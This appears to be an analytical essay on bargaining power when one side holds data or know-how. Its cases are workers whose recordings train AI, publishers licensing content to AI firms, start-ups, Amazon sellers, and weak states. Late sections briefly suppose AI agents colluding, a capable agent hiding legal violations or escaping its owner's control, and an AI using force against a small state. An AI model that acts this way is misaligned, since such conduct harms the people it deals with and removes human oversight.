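In an invented example that fits the model, three identical workers each produce 100 per period and split the surplus evenly with the firm. Any one worker's recordings are enough to train an AI that raises output to 120 per job. The figures in the table are combined over both periods.

| Who controls the recordings | Each worker gets | Firm gets per worker |
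|---|---|---|
| Nobody, under a surveillance ban | 100 | 100 |
| The firm, and workers are unaware | 50 | 170 |
| The firm, and workers hide everything | 50 | 50 |
| Each worker separately | 50 | 170 |
| The workers together | 110 | 110 |

With no AI, a worker earns 50 in each period. If workers don't realize that the firm is recording their work to train an AI, they earn 50 in the first period and nothing in the second, because the firm no longer needs them. Workers who do realize it may hide their know-how. If hiding costs them nothing and they all do it, they produce nothing in the first period and earn 50 in the second. Hiding hurts the firm too, so the firm could gain by credibly promising not to train on their work. Hiding also works only while everyone does it, because once one colleague has taught the AI enough, the others can no longer protect themselves by hiding what they know.

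Individual ownership removes workers' reason to hide, because they can charge for their recordings. But if one of three workers refuses, the firm can use the other two's recordings, so no single worker's consent is worth anything to it. Cullen and colleagues prove that when three or more identical workers have fully interchangeable data, individual ownership leaves each of them worse off than a ban would, even if the workers have all the bargaining power. When the data overlap less, individual ownership can help them.

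If the workers own the recordings together and bargain as a union, a breakdown in talks leaves the firm with neither workers nor recordings. The workers then get half of the higher output, and the firm also does better than under a ban. However, the firm would much prefer individual ownership, which gives it 170 per worker instead of 110. An employer might therefore support individual ownership, the policy that most workers say they want.

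The model assumes that the union bargains as skillfully as a single worker and has no internal disputes. It also assumes that a firm can stop using someone's data when talks fail, which is often impossible. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support worker who replaces an AI's bad answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The correction goes into a log, then a library of example answers, then training data, and then the assistant's successor. The firm can delete the correction from the library if the system recorded who wrote it, but once the correction has changed an AI's weights, there is no separate item to remove.

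Ekelhart and colleagues note that companies can delete an adapter, a small trained add-on to a model, only as a whole. A group whose work trained an entire adapter could therefore demand its deletion, which a single member could not do. This gives collective ownership a technical advantage that the economic model leaves out. Workers would still do better to settle terms before training starts.

### What would a data union need?

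Outside the workplace, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should bargain together. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the price of information towards zero. Producers have earned a living partly through copyright and partly because extracting insights from large amounts of text was hard. AI makes this easy, and the gains then go to whoever has the capital to act on the insights.

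Vincent and colleagues want trusted intermediaries to hold many people's data and negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. They argue that AI companies would benefit too, since people who share in the gains supply better data. Their position paper doesn't estimate how much data producers would earn.

Antitrust law may be the first obstacle. In the United States, employees can bargain together through a union, but publishers or freelance writers who agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. ASCAP and BMI, which sell joint licences for songs, have operated under antitrust decrees since 1941. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a "safe harbor" for data ventures, but concede that a cartel of information producers could also harm markets.

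A group must also stop its members from selling separately. If the two technicians jointly ask for 50, the AI can privately offer one of them 30. That technician gets 5 more than an equal share of the joint price, the other gets nothing, and the AI saves 20. A third technician who has similar records and never joined could undercut them both. The group therefore has to include nearly everyone whose data the AI could use instead, but people who expect others to refuse separate deals have the most to gain by selling.

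Members may disagree about how to divide the money. Suppose an expert's records are worth 90 to the AI, a novice's add a further 10, and sellers get half the value of their data. Together the two would get 50, but an equal split would give the expert only 25, less than the 45 the expert could get alone. Paying by contribution would keep the expert in the group, if someone can measure contributions. Underpaying experts can also hurt the AI. In the model from *Market Design for AI* (2026), a large supply of overlapping work from ordinary creators keeps the price of data too low to attract the innovators whose work the AI most needs.

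The AI may also find data elsewhere. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) points out that free public datasets limit what private sellers can charge. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, can also limit prices where a program can check the answers. In the example with three workers, suppose the firm could use outside data to train an AI that produces 90 per job. A breakdown in talks would then cost the firm 30 per job instead of 120, and each worker's second-period wage would fall from 60 to 15 even if all three stuck together.

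### Publishers try refusing and suing

Many news publishers refuse access to their pages through robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, starting in mid-2023. In the six weeks after blocking, their weekly visits fell by about 7% compared with publishers that had not blocked. Visits by a panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain fall, so the loss of crawler visits probably does not explain the whole decline. Zhao and Berman suspect that fewer people visited these publishers because AI answers mentioned them less often. Their main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results.

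A publisher that blocks AI crawlers on its own risks losing readers to rivals while the AI still gets the news elsewhere. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites estimates that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, but only about 10% of the top million do. An AI company that respects these restrictions loses some of the best material but keeps access to most of the web.

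Charging for access has the same weakness. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets each site set a price per crawl. In January 2026 Cloudflare bought Human Native, a British marketplace for AI data, according to CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *AI in the Screen Sector* (2026). Such systems make small payments practical but don't stop sites with similar content from undercutting one another.

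A lawsuit can make it expensive for an AI company to take data without a deal. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI (The New Indian Express, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). If OpenAI wins, publishers will have much less to offer in a licensing deal, because AI companies could legally train on their articles without one.

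Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The payment therefore reflects what piracy could have cost Anthropic in court, not how much the books improved its models. The authors sued as a class, which includes every eligible author who does not opt out, so they didn't have to persuade one another to join.

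### Selling alone and selling together

Most publishers that sell to AI companies do so separately. In November 2026 Condé Nast became the latest to sign a multi-year deal with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The same month, after years of relying on fair use, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

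The Associated Press deal came in the week of the US midterm elections, when its vote counts were urgent and hard to replace. It fits a wider shift among publishers towards selling live access or attribution. Media and the Machine counted 2 such deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. An AI company needs to learn an archive only once, but it has to keep buying the latest news, much as an AI would have to keep paying a technician for information about buildings that kept changing.

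The owner of a single old article may have almost nothing to bargain with. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that one work often adds almost no value to a huge training set, and that buyers usually want a whole collection or continuing access to it. This favours large owners, unless small ones can bargain together.

The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, is an attempt at collective bargaining over content, open to publishers of any size. Yahoo pays it one blanket fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so new companies pay less. Members' shares depend on how much of their content the AI uses and whether it credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee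 of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A blanket fee also prevents the buyer from playing members off against one another article by article.

Neither side has disclosed what Yahoo pays. Guaglione cites a model-based estimate by the analytics firm Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. However, the collective's first customer is a search company, not a leading AI developer. A separate coalition called SPUR, which the New York Times joined in October, is seeking common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards are legally safer than a common price, but members can still undercut one another.

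### Who ended up with the money?

Data deals have mostly benefited the companies that had collected other people's work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 publicly known deals. Only 16 disclosed an amount, for a total of about $677 million, less than half of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who had created the data, and the only figure disclosed among those six was $2,500.

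Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote its posts received nothing. News Corp got a deal worth roughly $250 million over five years from OpenAI. Jia and colleagues could not see most contracts, and a publisher might pass on some of the money through wages, so creators may have received more than the public record shows. Still, the pattern is an awkward fit for the theory of bargaining over data, because Reddit could charge a high price by combining millions of people's posts, but its users had not formed a union and its terms let it keep the proceeds.

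Journalists may not know that their employer has sold their work, in which case they cannot bargain for a share of the payment. In *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google* ("Mediahuis received 40 million euros from Google through a secret deal"), Cochez (2026) reported on an internal document from Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher, that described the payment as compensation for copyright violations by AI bots. The chief executive had recently suggested the opposite and called for more state support in the fight with Google. Mediahuis replied that the money covered only Google News Showcase, a free news service, but Cochez (2026) says in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* that the document contradicts this. Claessens (2026) reports in *Vlaamse Vereniging voor Journalisten eist transparantie over deals* that the Flemish journalists' association then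 called on media companies to be open about their deals with big technology firms.

A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) concludes that end users, rather than AI companies, would largely pay for copyright royalties, presumably through higher prices. Creators could still gain, but partly at the expense of those users.

Unions have won control over data more often than a share of the revenue. Cullen and colleagues cite the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose 2023 contract stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Its 2025 agreement with video-game companies also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. This closely resembles collective ownership in the model, because a breakdown in talks deprives the employer of both the workers and their digital copies.

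Actors have an advantage that most data suppliers lack. A studio that wants a particular actor's face or voice cannot get it from anyone else, so even one actor's refusal matters. But a company that only wants to teach an AI how people move and speak can choose from thousands of other recordings.

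## How have small firms fared against much larger ones?

Some workers have used private knowledge to make themselves very hard to replace. In the 1950s the sociologist Michel Crozier studied the maintenance workers in the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, and he described them in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Strict rules governed pay, promotion and most daily decisions there. Machine breakdowns were the one important event that no rule could predict, and only the maintenance workers knew how to deal with them. They taught one another by word of mouth and stopped machine operators from attempting even simple repairs. Blueprints and written instructions disappeared from the factories.

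They mostly gained independence, since fixed pay scales left little room for a raise. Supervisors could not judge their work, and the operators, who had to catch up after every stoppage, took care not to offend them.

Secrecy was only part of the mechanics' protection. The monopoly's staff had secure jobs, so managers could not simply dismiss a mechanic who refused to explain a repair, and no competitor could take the monopoly's customers while a machine stood idle. A private company would probably have paid an engineer to write a new manual. Crozier also thought that this kind of power tends to undermine itself, because once experts can deal with a problem reliably, others can turn their methods into rules and the organisation no longer needs the experts. The mechanics' power could therefore last only while breakdowns stayed unpredictable and nobody wrote rules for repairing them.

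### Start-ups and corporate investors

A start-up cannot keep its technology that secret, because investors want to know what they are paying for. Arrow's paradox is most acute when the investor is a large company in the same industry. Such a company can offer factories, salespeople and customers that an ordinary venture capital fund lacks, but it is also the investor best able to copy the product.

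Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, analysed 1,646 young start-ups that received funding in the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions weakly, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention targeted the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, this overlap made investment more likely. When a deal didn't happen, the start-up kept its secret but got nothing for it from the company that could have used it best. The pattern is consistent with start-ups fearing imitation, though there is no record of which side declined the missing deals.

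Many start-ups accept the risk. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt followed 701 American technology start-ups through their funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. All had attracted professional investors, so they probably had some choice. Corporations invested in about one in five rounds, and 55% of the start-ups took corporate money at least once. They were more likely to take it when they needed an unusually large sum or expensive manufacturing capacity.

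Start-ups were also more likely to accept corporate investment when they could defend themselves. One defence was secrecy, which works better in some industries than in others. Another was to wait for a later funding round, when the technology is usually part of a finished product and earlier investors can help resist a corporation's demands. The need for money mattered considerably more than secrecy. A typical difference between start-ups (one standard deviation) in their need for money changed the likelihood of a corporate investment by 10%, compared with 4% for timing and 2% for how well secrecy worked in their industry.

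Patents made no clear difference, which is surprising given Dushnitsky and Shaver's result. Katila and colleagues suggest that a patent reveals too much to competitors, and that corporations may prefer start-ups whose technology they can use freely. A patent could then make a founder more willing to deal and an investor less willing, leaving little overall effect.

Founders also benefited from having several investors to choose from. One corporate investor told Katila and colleagues that it offered plain terms, asked for no exclusivity or unusual rights to information, and welcomed other corporations as co-investors, all to put founders at ease. One founder let a large company resell the start-up's product but refused to let it invest. The corporations had needs too. Ma (2016) found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that they typically begin investing in start-ups after their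 own innovation has deteriorated.

Some start-ups fared worse. Another corporate investor said that its stakes in start-ups had given it leverage in contract negotiations with them and a say in what they developed. A venture capitalist warned that a start-up that takes corporate money too early can become the corporation's development arm. Katila and colleagues measured whether deals happened, not what share of the gains founders kept or how often investors copied them.

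The right allies can partly make up for weak secrecy. According to Battistini (2015), a later study by Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger found that "social defences", meaning protection through a start-up's relationships, could replace trade secrets or good timing. A corporation that wants to hear about future deals has reason not to anger the investors who bring them.

### Sellers on Amazon

A shop that sells through Amazon has fewer alternatives than a start-up looking for money, because Amazon controls access to the customers. The shop also cannot hide its sales from Amazon, which processes every order. At least at first, the seller has private knowledge that people want a particular product and of where to source it. Amazon can learn about the demand by watching the sales, and then sell the product itself.

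Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, measured how often Amazon starts selling products that independent sellers already offer on its site. In June 2013 they identified 163,853 products, from toys to electronics, that only independent sellers offered there. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It favoured products with higher prices, sales and ratings. Each doubling in the number of sellers offering a product raised the odds of Amazon's entry by 22%, perhaps because products with many sellers are easy to obtain.

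Amazon was somewhat less likely to compete with sellers who had to explain their products. The odds of entry were about 10% lower for each additional customer question that sellers answered per month. Amazon may have wanted to avoid learning the answers itself or discouraging the sellers who provided them, but Zhu and Liu could not tell which. Either way, local knowledge protected sellers a little even though Amazon could read every answer.

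Customers gained from Amazon's entry. Prices were about the same as for similar products that Amazon did not sell, but shipping was $1.84 cheaper and sales appeared to be much higher. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering the product. Sellers who had lost a product to Amazon also cut their product range by 24% relative to other sellers.

At 3% every ten months, Amazon would enter about a sixth of the products within five years. Many sellers drop products faster than that. More than 40% had stopped offering even the comparable products that Amazon had not entered. A seller who keeps finding new products can therefore make money from each one before Amazon notices it, much as the technician can earn from news about buildings that keep changing. But the 3% is an average, and sellers have the most to lose on the successful products that Amazon prefers. Zhu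 and Liu add that Amazon had probably taken many of the most attractive products before June 2013.

They suggest that sellers could raise prices to make a product look less popular, conceal their suppliers, or sign exclusive contracts with manufacturers. Raising prices means giving up some of the product's success to protect the rest. An exclusive contract seems better because it still works after Amazon has learned everything about the product.

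The European Commission began investigating Amazon's use of sellers' data in 2019. Its preliminary view was that Amazon relied on sellers' non-public data to guide its own retail decisions, and that this distorted competition, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022). The data included sellers' revenue, terms of sale and stock levels, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). In December 2022 the Commission made binding Amazon's promise not to use such data in the retail business that competes with those sellers. The promise covers automated tools as well as employees, according to Wiggin's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon*. It lasts five years, an independent trustee monitors it, and the Commission can fine Amazon for breaking it, according to SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022).

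The promise restores only part of the sellers' secrecy, because Amazon publishes customer reviews and sales rankings, and Zhu and Liu point out that its buyers could find promising products by browsing the website. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law, has since added a similar ban with no expiry date. Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (2026) that the law imposes rules on a few very large technology companies in advance, instead of punishing them afterwards. *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Amazon and five other companies still probably break the Act too often, though its complaint concerns consumers' choices more than sellers' data.

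In Britain, Amazon faces a £2.7 billion class action over alleged misuse of data. A tribunal allowed Amazon to ask sellers for evidence but required it to tell them that refusing would not endanger their business relationship, according to Law360's *Amazon Can Seek Seller Evidence In £2.7B Data Misuse Claim*. This requirement suggests that sellers cannot easily leave Amazon.

### When the stronger side loses its secret

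Losing a secret can also show what it was worth to its holder. A hospital that buys coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, does not know the lowest price the manufacturer would accept. Between 2009 and 2014, many American hospitals joined a database that showed what other hospitals paid for the same supplies. *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2019) compared the prices these hospitals paid before and after joining.

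Most hospitals gained little. The average stent cost about $1,615, and hospitals that had been paying low or moderate prices saw no clear change. Hospitals whose prices for a brand had been in the top fifth saved $27 per stent, or $71 (about 4% of the average price) if they bought the brand in large quantities. Across 52 kinds of supplies, the savings were largest for devices that doctors choose themselves, such as stents and artificial hips. Hospitals that had paid high prices for large quantities of these devices saved 3.9%.

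Hospitals apparently gained from the database by learning what the manufacturers would accept, rather than by letting managers see which of their purchasing staff negotiated badly. Newly launched stents offered a test, because the database had no useful prices for them for several months. If purchasing staff had been trying harder because they expected comparisons, prices should have fallen at once. Clear savings, of about $30 per stent for hospitals paying the most, appeared only once the prices were available.

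Hospitals did not gain more partly because contracts often fixed prices for some time, so most months brought no new negotiation. When high-paying hospitals did renegotiate, they saved about $76 per stent. Purchasing staff were busy and seem to have concentrated on the largest orders. Doctors' loyalty to particular brands may also have stopped hospitals from threatening to switch. Even among large orders, the database reduced the spread of prices by only about 6%. Knowing the other side's limit helps a buyer less if the buyer has no time to use the information or cannot switch suppliers.

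Car buyers provide a cleaner measure. In *$1,000 Cash Back* (2006), Meghan Busse, Jorge Silva-Risso and Florian Zettelmeyer compared advertised rebates that car manufacturers gave to customers with discounts they gave to dealers, which customers often did not know about. If both sides knew everything, it should make little difference who received the money, because the surplus to be divided would grow by the same amount. But customers ended up with 70% to 90% of a rebate and only 30% to 40% of a dealer discount. A dealer could therefore keep roughly $300 to $600 more of a $1,000 discount by not telling the customer about it.

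Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso studied the effect of the internet on car prices in the same year. Buyers could now look up the invoice price that dealers paid, and use websites that referred them to dealers. Together these lowered prices by 1.5%, which was 22% of the dealer's average gross margin. The hospitals' 4% may likewise be a much larger share of the surplus, since a stent's price is a poor guide to what it costs to make. Part of the car buyers' gain came from the referrals rather than from knowing the invoice price. The internet helped people who disliked haggling but not those who enjoyed it, so good information may help most where negotiating skill is lacking.

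### What protected the weaker side?

The tobacco mechanics and the Amazon sellers both began with knowledge that the larger organisation lacked. The mechanics kept theirs longer because a repaired machine does not show how the mechanic fixed it, while every sale on Amazon adds to Amazon's records. Cameras and sensors in the tobacco factories would have put the mechanics in much the same position as the sellers.

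Start-ups also have to reveal a great deal, but they can make investors compete with one another. Having several possible investors is a different advantage from offering something that has no substitute. A start-up with a unique technology but only one possible investor would still risk having the investor copy it. A seller with an exclusive supply contract could do well on Amazon even if it had no other marketplace to sell on.

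Law helped in every case where the weaker side did well for long. It made the mechanics hard to dismiss and gave start-ups a remedy against theft. Even trade secrets depend on the law, because an owner who only hides information cannot stop a former employee from selling it. The Amazon sellers had the weakest legal protection during Zhu and Liu's study, and the European rules came years later.

None of these cases isolates the effect of secrecy. Katila and colleagues' 2% comes closest, but it measures willingness to make a deal, not the terms. The evidence also probably overstates how well the weaker side does. A start-up that lost its idea before finding a professional investor would not be among the 701, and Crozier would have had little reason to describe a mechanic whose employer had quietly written down the repairs.

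### Is a far more capable AI like a large firm?

In July 2022 the European Commission described Amazon's retail decisions as driven mostly by automated systems. Sellers on Amazon were therefore already competing partly with software that learned from their sales, although it was much less capable than today's AI agents.

Large firms are slow, however, which gave several of the weaker parties time. Zhu and Liu note that Amazon could not offer every attractive product itself. An AI that could investigate a product, find its manufacturer and write the answers to customers' questions within an hour would ease that limit. If it raised Amazon's rate of entry tenfold, to 30% every ten months, Amazon would start selling 88% of the products within five years instead of 17%. Amazon would still have reasons to leave many products alone, because its warehouse space is limited and it earns fees from independent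 sellers.

Large firms are also divided internally. What a company's investment arm learns from a start-up may never reach the engineers who could copy it, and the tobacco monopoly's managers could not get their own mechanics to explain a repair. Copies of one AI model working in different departments, however, could share what they learn almost immediately. They would have no careers or workshop loyalties to protect, unless training produced something similar. Their owner could stop them from sharing information, as Amazon's promise about sellers' data requires. Access records would make such a barrier easier to check, but it would be hard to restore once someone had trained a shared model on the data.

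The same speed can help the weaker side. An AI delegate working for a hospital could always compare prices, and could ask to renegotiate as soon as a contract allowed. A shortage of time accounted for much of the limit on the hospitals' savings. Cheap agents can relieve that shortage, though they could do less about a surgeon who insists on one brand.

Competition between AI companies could still protect an inventor, as competition between investors protected the founders, unless one company got far ahead or the companies' AI agents colluded.

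The legal protection that small firms have against larger ones is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI agents. A company faces the same lawsuits and fines for the actions of an AI agent it owns as for those of its employees, but a very capable agent may be better at hiding a violation. It could study a start-up's design and achieve the same result in a different way, leaving the start-up with little evidence to show a judge. Enforcing a judgment would be even harder against an agent that has no identifiable owner or that its owner cannot control. The start-ups and the Amazon sellers faced opponents with far more money and better lawyers, but those opponents had assets a court could seize and reputations they wanted to keep.

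## How have weak states fared, and what changes when the stronger side can use force?

A small firm can usually sue a large one, but a weak state seldom has that option against a powerful state, because no court can reliably make the powerful state obey a ruling. The powerful state may also have an army. Weak states are therefore the closest human precedent for people who face an AI that nobody can punish.

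### Indonesia's virus samples

Since 1952 countries have sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network tracks new strains and passes some of them to vaccine makers. For decades it had no formal agreements about what the countries supplying the samples would get in return. In December 2006 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that the country would stop sending samples of H5N1, a deadly bird flu. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), the decision was reportedly a reaction to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from an Indonesian strain. Countries like Indonesia could not afford such vaccines.

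Indonesia had unusual leverage that winter. *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data* (Rourke, 2020) reports that human cases there rose from 19 in 2005 to 55 in 2006, and that about 80% of the 2006 patients died. In 18% of cases it was unclear whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry, so the virus might have been starting to spread between people. This made Indonesia look like the probable source of the next pandemic. Many governments were rushing to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs. Elbe describes how developing countries that expected to miss out on these supplies began to question why they should give samples away.

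Everyone knew Indonesia had the samples, but without them other countries could not see how the virus was changing. The samples were therefore much like the technician's local data. Indonesia also claimed a legal right to withhold them under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises each state's authority over its genetic resources. Fidler thought this was a poor use of a treaty meant to conserve nature, since Indonesia had done nothing to cultivate the virus and wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that withholding samples would violate the International Health Regulations. Rourke replies that the new regulations were not yet in force when Indonesia stopped sharing, and that they do not require countries to share samples.

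The refusal lasted for most of 2007, and Indonesia resumed some sharing that September (Garrett and Fidler, 2007, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*). By then WHO's member states had agreed to negotiate over access to vaccines. In 2011 they completed the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which manufacturers that use the laboratory network make yearly payments and sign supply agreements. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million in payments, more than 100 supply agreements, and a claim on about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Indonesia therefore won a framework that serves all countries rather than a large payment for itself.

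Indonesia took a considerable risk by withholding its H5N1 samples. David Heymann, a WHO official, warned that without them, vaccines might not match Indonesian strains, which would endanger Indonesians first (WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*). The refusal also made it harder for everyone else to detect a pandemic early. Indonesia's threat to keep withholding samples was believable partly because it expected to get little vaccine even if it cooperated.

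In 2009, before the framework existed, a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a fast-spreading pandemic. Affected countries shared samples without asking for anything in return. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) describes how rich countries bought nearly all the vaccine that companies could make and pledged donations only after learning that one dose was enough for adults and that the virus was mild. The United States promised 10% of its purchases, then postponed the donation when supplies ran short. Developing countries had little to bargain with, because no single country's samples were essential.

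Samples also lose much of their bargaining value once they leave the country. In 2012 a doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a specimen of a new coronavirus, later named MERS, to a Dutch laboratory, apparently without the health ministry's consent. The laboratory sequenced the virus and applied for a patent. Saudi Arabia protested, but the Dutch researchers already had the genome. During the West African Ebola epidemic, foreign teams took samples home, and some later said returning them might be impractical. China, by contrast, kept its samples of another bird flu, H7N9, from American government scientists for more than a year. Rourke points out that the 2011 framework imposes no direct legal penalty for withholding such samples.

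### The same bargain in 2026

Countries are now trying to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits (Morich 2026, *The Pandemic Agreement on Hold*). In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) compares an African proposal with one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the samples and data and when a user would owe something in return.

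Developing countries pressed for binding contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In November Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, "WHO reports progress in negotiations on pandemic agreement"). The annex was still unfinished, and the deadline is now May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

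Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that control over samples gives countries reliable leverage. A virus that spreads as widely as COVID-19 is easy to obtain elsewhere, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the planned system. An AI model that designs vaccines may also learn from millions of viral sequences, and nobody can show that one country's sequence led to a particular product. Love proposes that governments instead let companies sell pandemic products only if they have a contract with WHO. A company can find another sample more easily than another large market. The proposal works only if enough governments enforce it, and Love accepts that some may ignore it in an emergency.

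### Canals, bases and cod

Weak states have also done well with hardly any secrets. Habeeb, in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, argues that military strength is a misleading measure of bargaining power. The outcome also depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, how far it can get what it wants on its own, and how good its alternatives are. The book's three main cases are Panama's dispute with the United States over the canal, Spain's negotiations over American military bases, and Iceland's "cod wars" with Britain.

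Panama's greatest advantage was the canal's location. *The Panama Canal Negotiations* (Habeeb and Zartman) follows the dispute from the riots of January 1964 to the treaty of 1977, which promised to hand the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The United States could have held the canal by force, but a hostile population could have made it expensive to protect and run. Panama also won support from other governments, which made keeping the canal diplomatically damaging. These facts were public, and Panama had good reason to publicize them.

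Spain also benefited from its location, but its bargaining position depended more on whether the Americans could find bases elsewhere. A base near the entrance to the Mediterranean was hard to replace, especially after Portugal's 1974 revolution made other bases in the region less certain. In a 1976 treaty, Spain secured more aid and a date for American missile submarines to leave the base at Rota. Better American alternatives would have weakened Spain's position regardless of what information it kept secret.

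Iceland relied mainly on resolve. Between 1958 and 1976 it extended its exclusive fishing zone from 4 to 200 nautical miles in several steps, and Britain sent warships to protect British trawlers. Iceland had only a few patrol vessels, which cut the trawlers' nets. Fish made up most of its exports, so Britain could see that Iceland would not easily give in. It also hosted a NATO base that helped track Soviet submarines, and threatened to leave the alliance. In 1976 Britain accepted the 200-mile zone in return for six months of limited fishing.

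In *Power and Negotiation* (2000), I. William Zartman and Jeffrey Rubin compared several such disputes and found that weaker parties seldom behave submissively and often borrow strength from allies, international opinion, or the stronger side's need for an agreement. They also found that unequal parties often negotiate more productively than equals, who can waste effort competing for status. Tufts Magazine describes another project by Rubin and a colleague in which some small countries did surprisingly well. It lists a strong relationship, an original idea and a reputation for honesty among the possible sources of power.

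These examples are encouraging, but researchers choose cases in which the two sides negotiated, which leaves out those in which the stronger side simply took what it wanted. Large states are also distracted. Britain had many concerns besides cod, while Iceland could give the dispute its full attention. A very capable AI could run thousands of negotiations at once without neglecting any of them.

### When the host learns the business

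Sometimes the side with the know-how faces a side that can legally seize its property. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. A foreign mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, because the host country needs its money and expertise. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and local managers and engineers learn to operate it. The host can then raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take over the mine.

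Chile's copper industry followed this course. Chileans gradually learned how to run the American-owned mines and sell the copper, and by 1971 Chile no longer needed to pay for the companies' knowledge, which had helped create the mines. That year the government nationalised the largest mines and deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, so the two main American owners received nothing for most of those mines.

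In 1987, Stephen Kobrin found that American manufacturers did not inevitably lose bargaining power in developing countries, as mining companies had. He studied 563 of their subsidiaries in 49 countries. A company could keep or even strengthen its position if its technology kept changing or if its factory depended on its plants in other countries. A government that seized such a factory would get the machines but not next year's designs. The technician whose buildings keep changing is in a similar position.

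### How much a threat of force leaves over

Force gives the stronger side an alternative to paying. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) analyzes what two sides can still negotiate when either can use force. Suppose two people have to divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each $20. Each has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight. In general, fighting destroys something the two sides could have shared, so there is always a peaceful settlement that both prefer, provided that neither enjoys gambling and they can divide the prize finely enough.

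Suppose an AI, or whoever controls it, and a small state both want a mineral deposit worth 100. The AI has a 95% chance of winning a fight, which would cost it 2 and the state 5. The AI expects 95 − 2 = 93 from a fight, so it will leave the state at most 7. The state expects 5 − 5 = 0, so any settlement would give it between 0 and 7. Peace saves the two sides 7 in total, and splitting that evenly would give the state 3.5.

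The state may have a secret about its resolve. Suppose that only the state knows what fighting would cost it, and that the AI thinks any amount from 0 to 5 equally likely. The lowest share that the state would accept is then 5 minus its cost. If the AI makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer of x, the state accepts with a probability of x/5, and the AI gains 7 − x compared with fighting. The AI's average gain is

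(7 − x) × x/5,

which is largest at x = 3.5. States with a cost above 1.5 accept this offer. The other 30% fight, and lose 19 times out of 20.

Keeping its cost secret gets the state about 1.2 more on average than it would get from an AI that knew the cost. That is 27% of the available surplus, slightly more than the quarter that a secret limit was worth in the camera sale. But the surplus here averages only 4.5, because the AI can take the deposit without an agreement. A failed bargain also starts a fight that the state will almost certainly lose, whereas the seller in the camera sale still had the camera.

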